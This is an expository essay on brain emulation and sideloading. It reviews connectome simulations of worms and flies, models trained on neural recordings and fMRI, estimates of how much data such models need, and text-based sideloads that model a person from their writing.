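Researchers have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986, and a laptop has easily enough computing power to simulate its 302 neurons. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* lists attempts to simulate the worm from about 1997 onwards, at the University of Oregon, Sony and Hiroshima University. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, built the most complete early model, with ion channels, muscles and a body. The simulated worm could crawl in a basic way, but signals ran only from its neurons to its body, so it could not respond to what it touched.

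The worm turned out to be difficult to model partly because most of its neurons appear to vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes, so modellers cannot simply copy the equations used for flies or mice. Wiring also differs between worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can vary between animals of the same age and sex.

Much of the worm's signalling also bypasses the synapses. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse and act on other cells. Researchers have matched peptides to receptors in 461 pairings so far. In 2023, Randi and colleagues measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by activating neurons with light and watching the others respond. The signals often took routes other than those the wiring diagram suggested, which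 the researchers attributed to signalling outside the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides.

The most advanced worm model is BAAIWorm, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University introduced in 2024. Unlike in OpenWorm, the simulated worm's movement changes what it senses. The model has 136 neurons, divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The researchers checked five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and derived the others from their functional groups.

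BAAIWorm zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. Removing its synapses or the fine branches of its neurons impaired forward movement, so the network does contribute to the behaviour. The evidence from brain activity is weaker. Correlations between pairs of neurons in the model differed from those in real worms by a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the model's synapses had been adjusted to reproduce the observed activity, so this error reflects the quality of the fit more than the model's ability to predict anything new. BAAIWorm also does not learn, though real worms readily associate smells with food.

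### The fruit fly

The fly model was a stronger test, because Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number and compared 164 predictions with experiments. Most of the predictions concerned feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The researchers activated sensory neurons in the model, recorded which others fired, and then activated or silenced those one at a time to see how MN9 responded. They did the same in living flies with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen, genetically engineered neurons on or off.

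| What the model predicted | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ten known cell types respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Activating each of those types extends the proboscis | 10 | 8 |
| Silencing types already found necessary weakens the response to sugar | 5 | 3 |
| Activating certain types in a broad screen lifts the proboscis | 11 | 10 |
| Activating the other types in the screen does not | 95 | 91 |
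| Silencing certain types weakens the response to water | 6 | 5 |
| Silencing certain other types does not | 5 | 4 |

Overall, 91% of the predictions were right, but that figure is inflated because most cell types in the broad screen don't move the proboscis. Predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87% on that screen, against the model's 95%, and the model missed four of the 14 types that did cause movement. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and report 84% accuracy without the screen.

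Two of the successes are hard to explain as luck. Researchers had linked a group of taste neurons, labelled by a receptor called Ir94e, to attraction to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding but not stop it when sugar was strong, and living flies behaved that way. In the circuit that makes flies clean their antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same target through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the target, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both would. Recordings confirmed this, and the probable reason is that the second group also excites neurons that inhibit the target. The grooming result is especially useful because Shiu and colleagues had tuned W on feeding.

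They also shuffled the connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connectome, but in one run out of 100 with shuffled strengths.

The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting one has no effect. As a result, the model wrongly predicted that Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, would not trigger feeding. It also missed the role of another cell type, Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, flies fed less, much as they did when the cells were silenced. Usnea probably relies on chemical signals that the model leaves out.

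Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined wiring data with training in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They modelled 64 types of neuron involved in seeing motion, taking the connections from the connectome and training the unknown values until the network could perform a visual task. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that the network's predictions matched neural recordings across dozens of experiments. The network was not trained on those recordings, so the match is good evidence that wiring and a known function together constrain a circuit tightly. The approach is harder to apply to parts of the brain whose function nobody can state so precisely.

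Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, uses wiring alone to infer what visual neurons in the fly do. He predicts that six types of these neurons help the fly see shapes and respond to the orientation of what it sees. Experimenters can now test these predictions.

### The embodied fly

In March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom and then eats. Futurism quotes him describing its behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

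Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Eon connected the brain model of Shiu and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Philip Shiu is now the company's head of engineering. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model runs, and software reads the activity of a few output neurons. One sets forward speed, two control steering, others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body.

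Engineers at Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The leg movements come from controllers that researchers had already trained to imitate walking flies. The demonstration includes none of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that coordinate the legs in a real fly. The company also describes the visual activity in the video as "decorative", since it barely affects behaviour, and acknowledges that learning, hunger and other internal states are largely missing.

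*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the fly's behavior was already built into the body. A short script that made it groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. The essay objects less to the engineering than to the word "upload", which implies that the whole animal has moved into the computer.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of Washington, makes a similar point by experiment. The group attached a model of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and randomly connected 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor activity into commands for the fly's six legs. The simulated body walked like a fly. The group concludes that realistic behaviour does not prove that the brain model is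 realistic, and expects that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes two outside researchers on what this means for Eon. Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the fly vision model, thinks that any random network connected to the body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thinks others should run a random connectome as a control. Shiu told the magazine that the demonstration was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

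The comparison with the sphinx fits walking better than feeding. In the sphinx, a trained network learned to use whatever the worm's neurons did. Eon describes fixed, hand-chosen links between particular neurons and behaviours, and in the earlier shuffling test random strengths almost never activated MN9, so a shuffled brain would probably fail to make Eon's fly eat. But sugar had already activated MN9 in the original brain model, and putting that model in a body added little evidence about the brain.

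More demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's connectome. People posted videos of fly brains apparently playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

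### Zebrafish and mice

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record around 80% of the brain's roughly 100,000 neurons at once. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes ZAPBench, a public test of how well models predict the future activity of more than 70,000 neurons from their past activity. The recordings come from a fish responding to a series of behavioural tasks. The first entries were statistical forecasting models and neural networks that treat the recording as a three-dimensional video. They do not simulate the fish's wiring, because proofreaders have not finished tracing it. Once they have, researchers will be able to test whether a model that includes the wiring predicts better than one given only past activity. The worm and fly data do not allow this comparison on the same scale.

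Smaller fish models already use some wiring data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations constrained by a partial connectome accurately predicted activity in the circuit that holds the eyes steady. Another model, simZFish, connects a simple neural network to a virtual eye and body. It reproduces the reflex that makes fish swim along with moving surroundings, and researchers have also tested it in a swimming robot.

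Modellers of mouse brains have had to invent most of the connections. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues built a model of about 52,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex, less than 0.1% of the brain's neurons. They used many separate experiments to estimate how likely each type of neuron was to connect to each other type, then adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings from living mice. The Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, published a model of 4.2 million rat neurons, also with inferred wiring. Researchers can use such models to check whether a set of assumptions is consistent with the recordings. But because the models do not represent any particular animal, researchers cannot use them to test whether a scan captures one. Eon nevertheless names a mouse brain as its next goal.

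### How much detail is enough

Davidad's plan depends on leaving out most of the brain's chemistry. Sebastian Seung has suggested that the human brain contains only a few hundred types of neuron, each recognisable from its shape and behaving in roughly the same way everywhere. If so, a wiring diagram would be nearly enough to emulate a brain. Davidad doubts this because he thinks that much of memory lies in the density of receptors at individual synapses, which can differ between neurons of the same type. He accepts that the size of a synapse might indicate that density. In that case, researchers could measure proteins in samples from each brain area, learn how they relate to shape, and use shape to infer them everywhere else.

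He sees about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are also an obstacle. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* points out that glia affect synapses and the speed of signals along axons. Another suspects that they do a lot of slow computation, which would take a lot of memory but little processing power to simulate, and complains that few people study them. Gap junctions, the electrical contacts that electron microscopes usually miss, are a simpler problem. Shiu and colleagues had to leave them out of their fly brain model, but better imaging could reveal them.

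A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that researchers should build rough emulations now and fix whatever breaks. Artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections, round off the weights or add noise, and the commenter expects brains to be at least as robust because they evolved in unreliable tissue. The commenter also expects detail to matter less in larger brains. In a worm, each neuron has a specialised job and an error in one can ruin a behaviour, but in a larger brain the neurons are more interchangeable and behaviour depends more on the wiring.

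Someone replied that rounding errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, while a missing mechanism affects every neuron in the same direction. They gave the example of LSD, which has an enormous effect on the mind even though perhaps only a microgram of an ordinary dose reaches the brain, or around ten molecules per synapse. A model that left out such a pathway could work well under most conditions and fail as soon as the pathway mattered. The optimist answered that LSD also has obvious effects on small groups of neurons in a dish, so cheap tests could catch that kind of error before anyone built a whole brain. They did not settle how many such tests would be needed.

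The fly model gives some evidence for both sides. When Shiu and colleagues raised or lowered W by 30%, accuracy fell only from 91% to 88% or 85%, although they adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Changing the strength of inhibition by half lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points. But when they assumed that glutamate excites neurons instead of inhibiting them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the broad screen rose from 1% to 16%. Errors in size did much less harm than an error in sign shared by a quarter of the neurons. That fits the reply better than the original argument. It also supports the optimist's point about testing, because experiments on feeding exposed the mistake.

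A crude model has done well in the fly, which has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. That contrast also seems to favour the optimist. However, the fly model has been tested only on brief reactions in two well-studied circuits, not on choosing a mate or remembering a smell, whereas the worm projects were trying to reproduce an entire animal.

Several participants in the dialogue want researchers to work through such questions on small systems. Davidad suggests organoids, tiny pieces of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity while it was alive, then scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recordings. Anders Sandberg proposes starting with an artificial network whose computation is already known, disguising it as brain tissue and generating fake scans from it. If the software could not recover the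 original network, it would be very unlikely to work on a real brain. However, the fake tissue would contain only the mechanisms its designers know about, so passing this test would not show that the software could handle unknown ones. One participant fears that researchers on a large project could end up adjusting their model endlessly, with so many free parameters that a bad model fitted the data well and nobody could tell what was missing.

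### What a small-animal emulation would have to show

After the fly announcement, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and measures of success. The field has no standard set of these, but the results above suggest what one would need to include.

An emulation should predict brain activity that its makers did not use to build it, ideally recorded from the same animal before the scan. Experimenters should also activate and silence neurons in the living animal and check that the emulation responds in the same way throughout the brain, because a statistical model may predict undisturbed activity without any of the right mechanisms. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this for every neuron in the worm, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. A fly has far too many neurons to test every combination, but *The fly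 connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests, from an analysis of the fly's wiring, that activity divides into small groups of neurons that hardly affect one another. If living flies work this way, experimenters could test one group at a time.

Behaviour is evidence about an emulated brain only if the body is not producing it largely on its own. The makers should therefore base the links between brain and body on measurements of real nerves and muscles, and settle them before testing. They should then run the same body with a shuffled connectome, a random network and a simple script in turn. If any of these performs as well as the emulation, the makers can't conclude anything about the emulated brain from the behaviour.

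Some signs of a working brain would be difficult to produce by accident. As a fly turns, a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons and tracks which way the animal is facing. Critics asked whether Eon's fly had this pattern. An earlier integrate-and-fire model of that circuit alone reproduced it, so a whole-brain emulation should produce it while the fly walks, without anyone adding it by hand. The emulation should also cope with situations its makers never tried and remain stable for days, and hunger and sleep should change its behaviour as they do in the animal.

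Memory would be the most demanding test, and the most relevant to copying people. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suggests checking whether an uploaded worm remembers where it had learned to look for food. Researchers could train one fly to avoid a smell and another to approach it, scan both, and see whether each emulation responds as its fly was trained to. Then they could reverse the training and see whether the emulations relearn as quickly as living flies do. The model of Shiu and colleagues could not pass the retraining test, however good the scan, because its synapses never change.

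## Training a model on recordings of brain activity

The makers of a neural sideload record a living person's brain, along with what the person senses and does, and train a neural network to predict the recording. Training sets all the network's internal numbers, so the makers don't have to map a connectome, measure synapses or choose equations for neurons. They do need a great deal of data, and the network can learn only about what the brain was doing during the recording.

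### Brain imitation learning

The essayist Gwern Branwen calls this approach brain imitation learning and credits the idea to an online commentator known as starspawn0. In *WBE and DRL* he treats each brain as a sample from a distribution of brains that all run roughly the same algorithm, and he wants the network to learn the algorithm. The same method produces a sideload if the last stage of training uses one person's recordings:

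1. Record the brain activity and behaviour of many people, using scanners or implants and wearable sensors.
2. Train one network to predict what each person's brain and body will do next.
3. Adapt the network to one person with a smaller set of that person's recordings.
4. Run the network on its own predictions, so that each predicted moment becomes part of the history from which it predicts the next.

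Let xᵢ(t) be the activity of person i's brain at time t, and bᵢ(t) the person's behaviour. The history hᵢ(t) contains everything recorded up to time t, plus what the person sees and hears at the next moment. Training minimises

L(θ, φ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p(xᵢ(t+1), bᵢ(t+1) | hᵢ(t); θ, φᵢ)

where p is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened next. Everyone shares the numbers in θ, while those in φᵢ belong to person i. In step 3 the makers leave θ alone, or nearly so, and fit a new φ.

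Branwen suggests choosing the shared numbers by meta-learning. Instead of looking for the θ that fits everyone best on average, developers look for one that fits any given person well after a little more training:

θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

Lᵢ is the error on person i's recordings, ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α and β set the size of each step. The expression in the outer brackets is θ after one step of training on person i. The formula adjusts θ until that step works well for everyone.

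Step 4 turns a forecasting tool into a sideload, but it also lets errors build up. During training the network always predicts from a real recording, whereas when it runs alone it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Nothing corrects those mistakes the way the teacher does in Egan's story.

Branwen's later proposal, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, deals with the poor state of the data. Researchers may have single-neuron recordings from one mouse, EEG from a second and brain slices from a third. EEG and fMRI cover the whole brain but don't measure individual neurons, while the most detailed recordings may cover only one neuron. There is hardly any data on some regions in any animal. Branwen expects that a single network trained on all of this would need an impossible amount of data and would leave large regions as "total nonsense".

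He would therefore divide the brain into regions. An AUNN is a type of network he had proposed earlier, which takes the position of a data point and predicts its value. In the modular version it also receives a label for the brain region and another for the individual, and the regions pass one another numerical summaries of their activity. In outline, the training error has two parts:

total error = Σᵣ (error on region r's own data) + λ × (error on whole-brain measurements)

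The whole-brain measurements could be EEG, fMRI or even IQ scores and personality questionnaires, and λ sets how much they count. Nobody has to know how the regions connect, because training keeps whichever connections make the combined output match the measurements. Branwen admits to "furiously handwaving" here. The training software cannot calculate which way to adjust the network from many of these measurements, so developers would need slower methods.

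To copy one person, developers would train a generic model on data from as many brains as possible, add whatever whole-brain data they had for that person, and then scan as many of the person's most informative brain regions as the budget allowed. The better the generic model, the less scanning they would need. They could also replace the model's version of a region with a detailed simulation whenever one became available. The proposal contains no experiments.

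### How much data a predictor needs

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) estimates recording times for simpler models and assesses seven ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One, the embodied digital twin, closely resembles brain imitation learning. Developers train a model to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour step by step, then give the model a virtual body and surroundings. The less ambitious sensory digital twin predicts only how neurons respond to sights or sounds. A third proposal is to fine-tune ordinary AI systems on brain data.

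The roadmap has a different purpose from sideloading. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, one of the roadmap's authors explains that researchers could copy particular strengths of the brain without importing whole brains. One such strength is people's resistance to tiny changes in an image that make software mistake a chihuahua for a microwave.

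For sensory twins, Mineault and colleagues pooled ten studies of the visual cortex and found that accuracy followed a simple curve:

F = σ(a log t + c)

F is the share of the explainable variation in neurons' responses that the model predicts, t is the recording time, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The constants a and c depend on the brain area. By this formula, reaching an F of 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in the first visual area of a macaque's cortex, 8 hours in the same area of a mouse, and 26 hours in V4, a later visual area in the macaque. A session with the electrodes they considered lasts at most 3 or 4 hours.

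The curve implies steep diminishing returns. If multiplying the recording time by some factor raises F from 50% to 80%, multiplying it by the same factor again raises F only to 94%. The estimates are also a best case, because the test images resembled the training images.

Most sensory twins have a core, which turns what the animal sees into useful features, and a readout for each neuron, which combines those features into a prediction. The core corresponds to θ and the readouts to φ. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested whether a core learned from some mice works for others. They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching videos. They then froze it and fitted only the remaining parts of the model to four new mice.

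The researchers scored each model by the correlation between predicted and real responses, divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise. Models trained from scratch needed more than an hour of data from each new mouse to exceed 0.65 in all four mice, while models with the shared core needed less than half an hour. The difference was larger for drifting striped patterns, which the researchers had kept out of training. Models with the core needed only 16 minutes of ordinary video to exceed 0.55 on these patterns, compared with more than an hour without it.

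*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) went further towards the embodied twin. The team, which includes two of the roadmap's authors, used recordings of 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice, comprising more than 150 billion measurements. OmniMouse can use past activity as well as video to forecast neural activity. Given one second of activity, it predicted the next second with a correlation of 0.25, or 0.34 when it also received the video. It was better at inferring behaviour from activity, with a correlation of 0.77 averaged across running speed, pupil size and gaze. The forecasting scores look worse than those of Wang and colleagues partly because Willeke and colleagues did not correct for noise.

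Enlarging the network beyond 80 million parameters helped little, while adding data continued to help. Willeke and colleagues conclude that data is the bottleneck, even for the comparatively simple visual system of a mouse. They suggest, by analogy with language models, that much larger datasets might bring sudden new abilities, but their own gains from more data were gradual. The mice did little except run on a wheel and look around, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could capture deliberate behaviour.

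### Predicting human brain activity

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so the largest human datasets come from fMRI, which measures blood flow as a sign of brain activity. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) uses over 1,000 hours of fMRI recordings from 720 people to train and test a model called TRIBE v2. The model uses existing AI systems to turn films, speech and text into numerical features, then predicts activity across the brain from them. The training data came from 25 people with many hours of scans each, and the test data came from the other 695.

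TRIBE v2 predicted a group's average brain response better than most members' own scans did, without using any data from the group. In the cleanest dataset, its correlation with the average was nearly 0.4, about twice the median person's. The comparison is less informative about individuals than it seems, because a single scan is noisy and even someone with a very typical brain may match the average poorly. A sideload also has to capture how a person differs from the average.

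The more relevant test used half of each new person's data, at most an hour, to fine-tune the model. The fine-tuned model was two to four times as accurate as a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. Some of that gain came from using a better kind of network, so it does not measure how much the shared training helped. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the hours of training data per person and showed no sign of levelling off.

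TRIBE v2 cannot run alone, because it predicts brain activity from what a person sees and hears. It would have no input for somebody lying in the dark planning a holiday. *BrainVista* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also uses past brain activity and was then run on its own predictions. The table compares its results with those of a linear regression given the same information, for 30 people watching videos of human actions. Overall correlation compares all the predicted and real values together, while pattern correlation compares the pattern across brain regions at each moment.

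| | 1 image ahead | 10 images ahead | 20 images ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainVista, overall correlation | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Linear regression, overall correlation | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| BrainVista, pattern correlation | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression, pattern correlation | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

An fMRI scanner typically takes an image every second or two, so twenty images cover less than a minute. By the twentieth image, BrainVista's overall correlation was barely above the regression's, and an earlier version of TRIBE, which was given only the videos, also scored 0.27. BrainVista kept a clearer lead in pattern correlation, where that version of TRIBE scored 0.18, so BrainVista's predictions do retain something from the person's earlier brain activity.

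Part of BrainVista's lead came from controlling how errors spread. In an ordinary network of this type, the model's mistaken predictions could alter its representation of the video. Yin and colleagues prevented this. On another dataset, the change raised the pattern correlation by only 0.008 at the first step but by 0.067 at the twentieth, so testing only single-step prediction would have shown little benefit. BrainVista received the real video throughout, and Yin and colleagues do not present its forecasts as faithful simulations of a brain.

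*BrainWorld* (2026) describes a similar method for generating longer sequences. The model generates 40 images at a time, calculates which brain regions were active together, and uses this and the latest images to generate the next 40. An anatomical scan, which stays fixed throughout, is the input that identifies the person, but it shows the shape of the brain rather than anything the person has learned.

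Even an accurate sideload's activity may correlate less and less with the person's, because brains are noisy and even a perfect copy would soon have different thoughts from the original. A free-running sideload should behave as the person typically would, so its makers need to compare the range of its activity and behaviour with the person's, as well as the match at each moment. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) does part of this comparison for a fish. The model predicts the activity of neurons throughout the brain, and its developers checked that the predictions preserved the overall distribution of brain states. A second component translates those states into behaviour. By searching for suitable patterns of activity, the developers produced a much wider range of behaviour than random stimulation did.

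### Fine-tuning AI models on brain data

Developers can also start with a working AI model and adjust it using brain recordings. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) describes speech models fine-tuned on the fMRI responses of several people listening to speech. The fine-tuned models needed a fifth as much fMRI data to predict brain activity, and their match with the brain improved by up to 50%. They also did better on tasks that depend on meaning.

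*Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) reports that fine-tuning improved the models' match with late language regions, where speech models had been weakest, and left their match with primary auditory regions about the same. This is some evidence that the models learned about language from the recordings, and not just about sound.

Training a model on one kind of brain recording can also help it predict another. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports gains on ECoG, which uses electrodes on the surface of the brain. ECoG follows activity much faster than fMRI but requires surgery. If the result holds more widely, makers of sideloads could collect most of their data from volunteers in ordinary scanners and add detail from the few people with implants. All these models are still general-purpose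 systems adjusted slightly towards the human average, so they are closer to brain-like AI than to sideloads.

### An information budget

Suppose a brain holds 10¹⁵ bits, or about ten bits for each of a hundred trillion synapses, and a scanner yields 10⁵ useful bits a second. The recording time is

T = D / R

where D is the number of bits to learn and R is the number of useful bits per second. With no generic model, D is 10¹⁵ and T is 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 300 years of non-stop recording.

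The assumed rate of 10⁵ bits a second is high for fMRI. A brain contains about 150,000 voxels two millimetres wide, so each would have to supply nearly one bit per second. A measurement carries one bit only if the variance of the signal is about three times that of the noise, and neighbouring voxels carry largely the same information. Implants give much cleaner data, but only from a small part of the brain.

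A generic model reduces D because the makers no longer have to learn what all brains have in common. Branwen thinks this shared part is very large because people have almost identical genomes and learn about the same world. He also points out that two artificial networks can have entirely different connections and still do nearly the same thing. He describes what separates individuals as "a few megabytes of personal history" and a few million letters of DNA. Christiano's figure of ten billion bits, from the early LessWrong discussion of side-loading, is several hundred times larger.

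| Bits to learn about the person | Assumption | Non-stop recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | No generic model | 317 years |
| 10¹² | A generic model supplies 99.9% | 116 days |
| 10¹⁰ | Christiano's allowance | 28 hours |
| 2.4 × 10⁷ | Three megabytes, following Branwen | 4 minutes |

At two hours in the scanner each day, the 116 days of scanning would take nearly four years. That would be tiring but possible, while 300 years would be impossible. The feasibility of neural sideloading therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured.

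The experiments only hint at how much data a shared core could save. A shared core cut the data needed from a new mouse by a factor of two to four, and brain-tuning cut the fMRI data needed for speech models by a factor of five. The second row of the table requires a factor of a thousand. The possible savings could be larger than those measured, because these generic models learned from only a few animals or people, or smaller, because brains probably differ less in how they process video and speech than in what they remember and know how to do. However good the core is, the makers still have to fit a readout for each new neuron or voxel.

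R is uncertain too. A bit is useful only if it reveals something about the person that the generic model did not already predict. Almost everything is new early in the recording, but later data mostly repeats what the model has learned, and the remaining unknowns appear rarely. Dividing D by a constant R therefore underestimates the recording time needed, and for some parts of a person R may be zero.

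### What a recording leaves out

In an exchange on LessWrong around 2021, a reader disagreed with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI. Byrnes had argued that people would probably understand the brain well enough to build AGI before they could emulate a brain. The reader proposed recording a lot of brain activity and behaviour, training a model to predict more of it, and running the model on its own output. The reader wrote that this would produce an emulated human without anyone needing to understand any brain algorithms.

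The reader expected this to work before other kinds of AGI because imitating a trained network is easier than training one from scratch. DistilBERT, for example, is a small language model that learned by copying a larger one, BERT. A human brain is also a network, already trained for decades. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* makes a similar case ("ems" are emulated people). It ranks learning by trial and error in a simulated world as harder than learning by imitation, and suggests using data from brain implants to train a network laid out roughly like a human brain.

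Byrnes replied that the result would not be an emulation. He gave the made-up example of a kiss in fourth grade that he had not thought about since. No recording of his adult brain would contain the memory, because it was never active during recording. Recovering it would require slicing up the brain and examining the synapses. In the budget, R is zero for that memory, and recording for longer does not help.

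The objection is decisive if the aim is to preserve a whole person. It is weaker if the aim is a copy that can do a job, because the makers can choose what to record. They can give an engineer hundreds of design problems and ask about past projects, and each answer activates some of the relevant memories. Recordings can still miss rare knowledge. A surgeon may know how to treat a complication that comes up once in ten years, but if nobody asks about it, the generic model will supply an average surgeon's response.

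Byrnes also doubted that a sideload would share the person's motives, and shared motives are much of the reason for wanting a copy of someone trustworthy. Motives depend on pain, hunger, hormones and other signals from the body, and the brain processes many of these in deep areas that are hard to record. TRIBE v2's results are consistent with this, since its scores were two to three times lower below the cortex than in it. Byrnes accepted that a network might learn some of the missing processes, as GPT-3 arguably had from text alone, but thought the case for trusting such a copy would then need much more careful argument.

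Other processes leave no visible trace for hours. In a separate discussion, Byrnes described how animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill. The aversion forms if the illness comes a few hours after the meal, but not if it comes within minutes or after several days. The cause is probably two chemical changes inside certain neurons, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. OmniMouse processes two seconds of data at a time, so it could not connect the meal to the illness. A network that processed a much longer history could, if its training data included enough such cases. The same applies to learning in general. To reproduce how a person acquires a skill over weeks of practice, for example, the makers would need recordings from before, during and after those weeks.

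Byrnes thought brain recordings would do little to help developers reach AGI first, whether or not ordinary deep learning can get there. He argued that if it can, developers can train on 100,000 years of YouTube videos, and a small amount of expensive brain data will add almost nothing. If deep learning is the wrong kind of algorithm, training it to predict brain activity will not fix it. That much video is nearly 800,000 times as long as the fMRI collection used for TRIBE v2. His argument assumes that an hour of brain data is not vastly more useful than an hour of video, and a defender of brain imitation could reply that recordings show some of the thinking that video leaves out. A supporter of the approach in the thread, who had been trying to popularise the name "brain imitation learning", conceded that rapid progress in ordinary deep learning would be a good reason to lose interest, but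 thought people should keep watching in case that progress stalled.

One way to fill in the missing memories is to combine recordings with a scan. At a workshop on brain emulation, a group that included Branwen discussed what they called "lo-fi uploading", and one member described how it might work in mice. Researchers would film and record the animals in a laboratory full of sensors, and train a network to control a virtual mouse in a matching virtual laboratory. They would then train a second network to predict the first one's internal numbers from scans of the animals' brains. If that worked, a scan could supply memories that were inactive during the recording.

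The researchers would need recordings and wiring maps from the whole brains of many animals. The MICrONS sample of mouse cortex, which combines the two, is a small start. Wang and colleagues accurately predicted the neurons' anatomical types from what their model had learned from the recordings. Lo-fi uploading would require the reverse, predicting function from anatomy in enough detail to tell one mouse's memories from another's.

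## Modelling a person from writing and behaviour

A text sideload needs no scanner or implant, so anyone with a language model and enough writing about a person can try to make one. Hobbyists have built detailed sideloads of themselves and their friends, and researchers have built cruder ones, usually called "digital twins", of thousands of people at once. Researchers can therefore compare these models with the people they are based on.

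### How to build one

Turchin and Sitelew sort facts about a person by how much each affects everyday behaviour. They put core facts, such as age, native language and strongest opinions, in the prompt, the text that the model receives before every answer. They recommend 100 to 500 core facts, with the most predictive first, because models retain the beginning of a long prompt best.

Long-term memories, which the person recalls only when something brings them to mind, can go into a separate file. Software searches this file for passages related to the question and gives the model only those, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The search works a little like human recall and stops a trivial memory from turning up in every answer. A third file contains chat logs, from which the model learns how the person talks.

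The model uses the files according to about 30 general rules, which are the same for every subject. They require it to reason before it answers and to write out what the person thinks, does and sees as well as what the person says. The rules also set the scene. Turchin found that an ordinary day works best, because a character who has just learned that he was resurrected reacts to the news and shows little of his own personality.

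The subject then questions the sideload and corrects it. He replaces wrong facts and adjusts the tone by banning a word, adding more samples of his style or writing a rule such as "be less rude". These corrections don't change the language model, so he can make several a day and move his files to a better model when one comes out. Turchin and Sitelew avoid fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the person's writing, because it is expensive, makes errors hard to trace and ties the sideload to one model.

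Some newer sideloads also store new memories. In early 2026, friends of a Russian scientist who had died in 2022 built one from about 4,000 pages of his messages, his papers and his relatives' recollections. Early on, it would accept that one of his articles had been published, then later talk about finishing it. Its makers added a list of facts that the software updates after every conversation and that overrides the older files. A brain emulation with frozen synapses would have no such record, though the list does not teach the sideload new skills. The makers still correct errors every day, and the sideload keeps bringing up the scientist's unfinished PhD.

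### Facts, vibe and insights

Turchin judged his own sideload on three measures. "Facts" is how accurately it answers questions about his life, "vibe" is how much it sounds and behaves like him, and "brilliant insights" is whether it produces valuable new ideas. After about a month's work, he put the scores at 70% for facts, 20% for vibe and nearly zero for brilliant insights.

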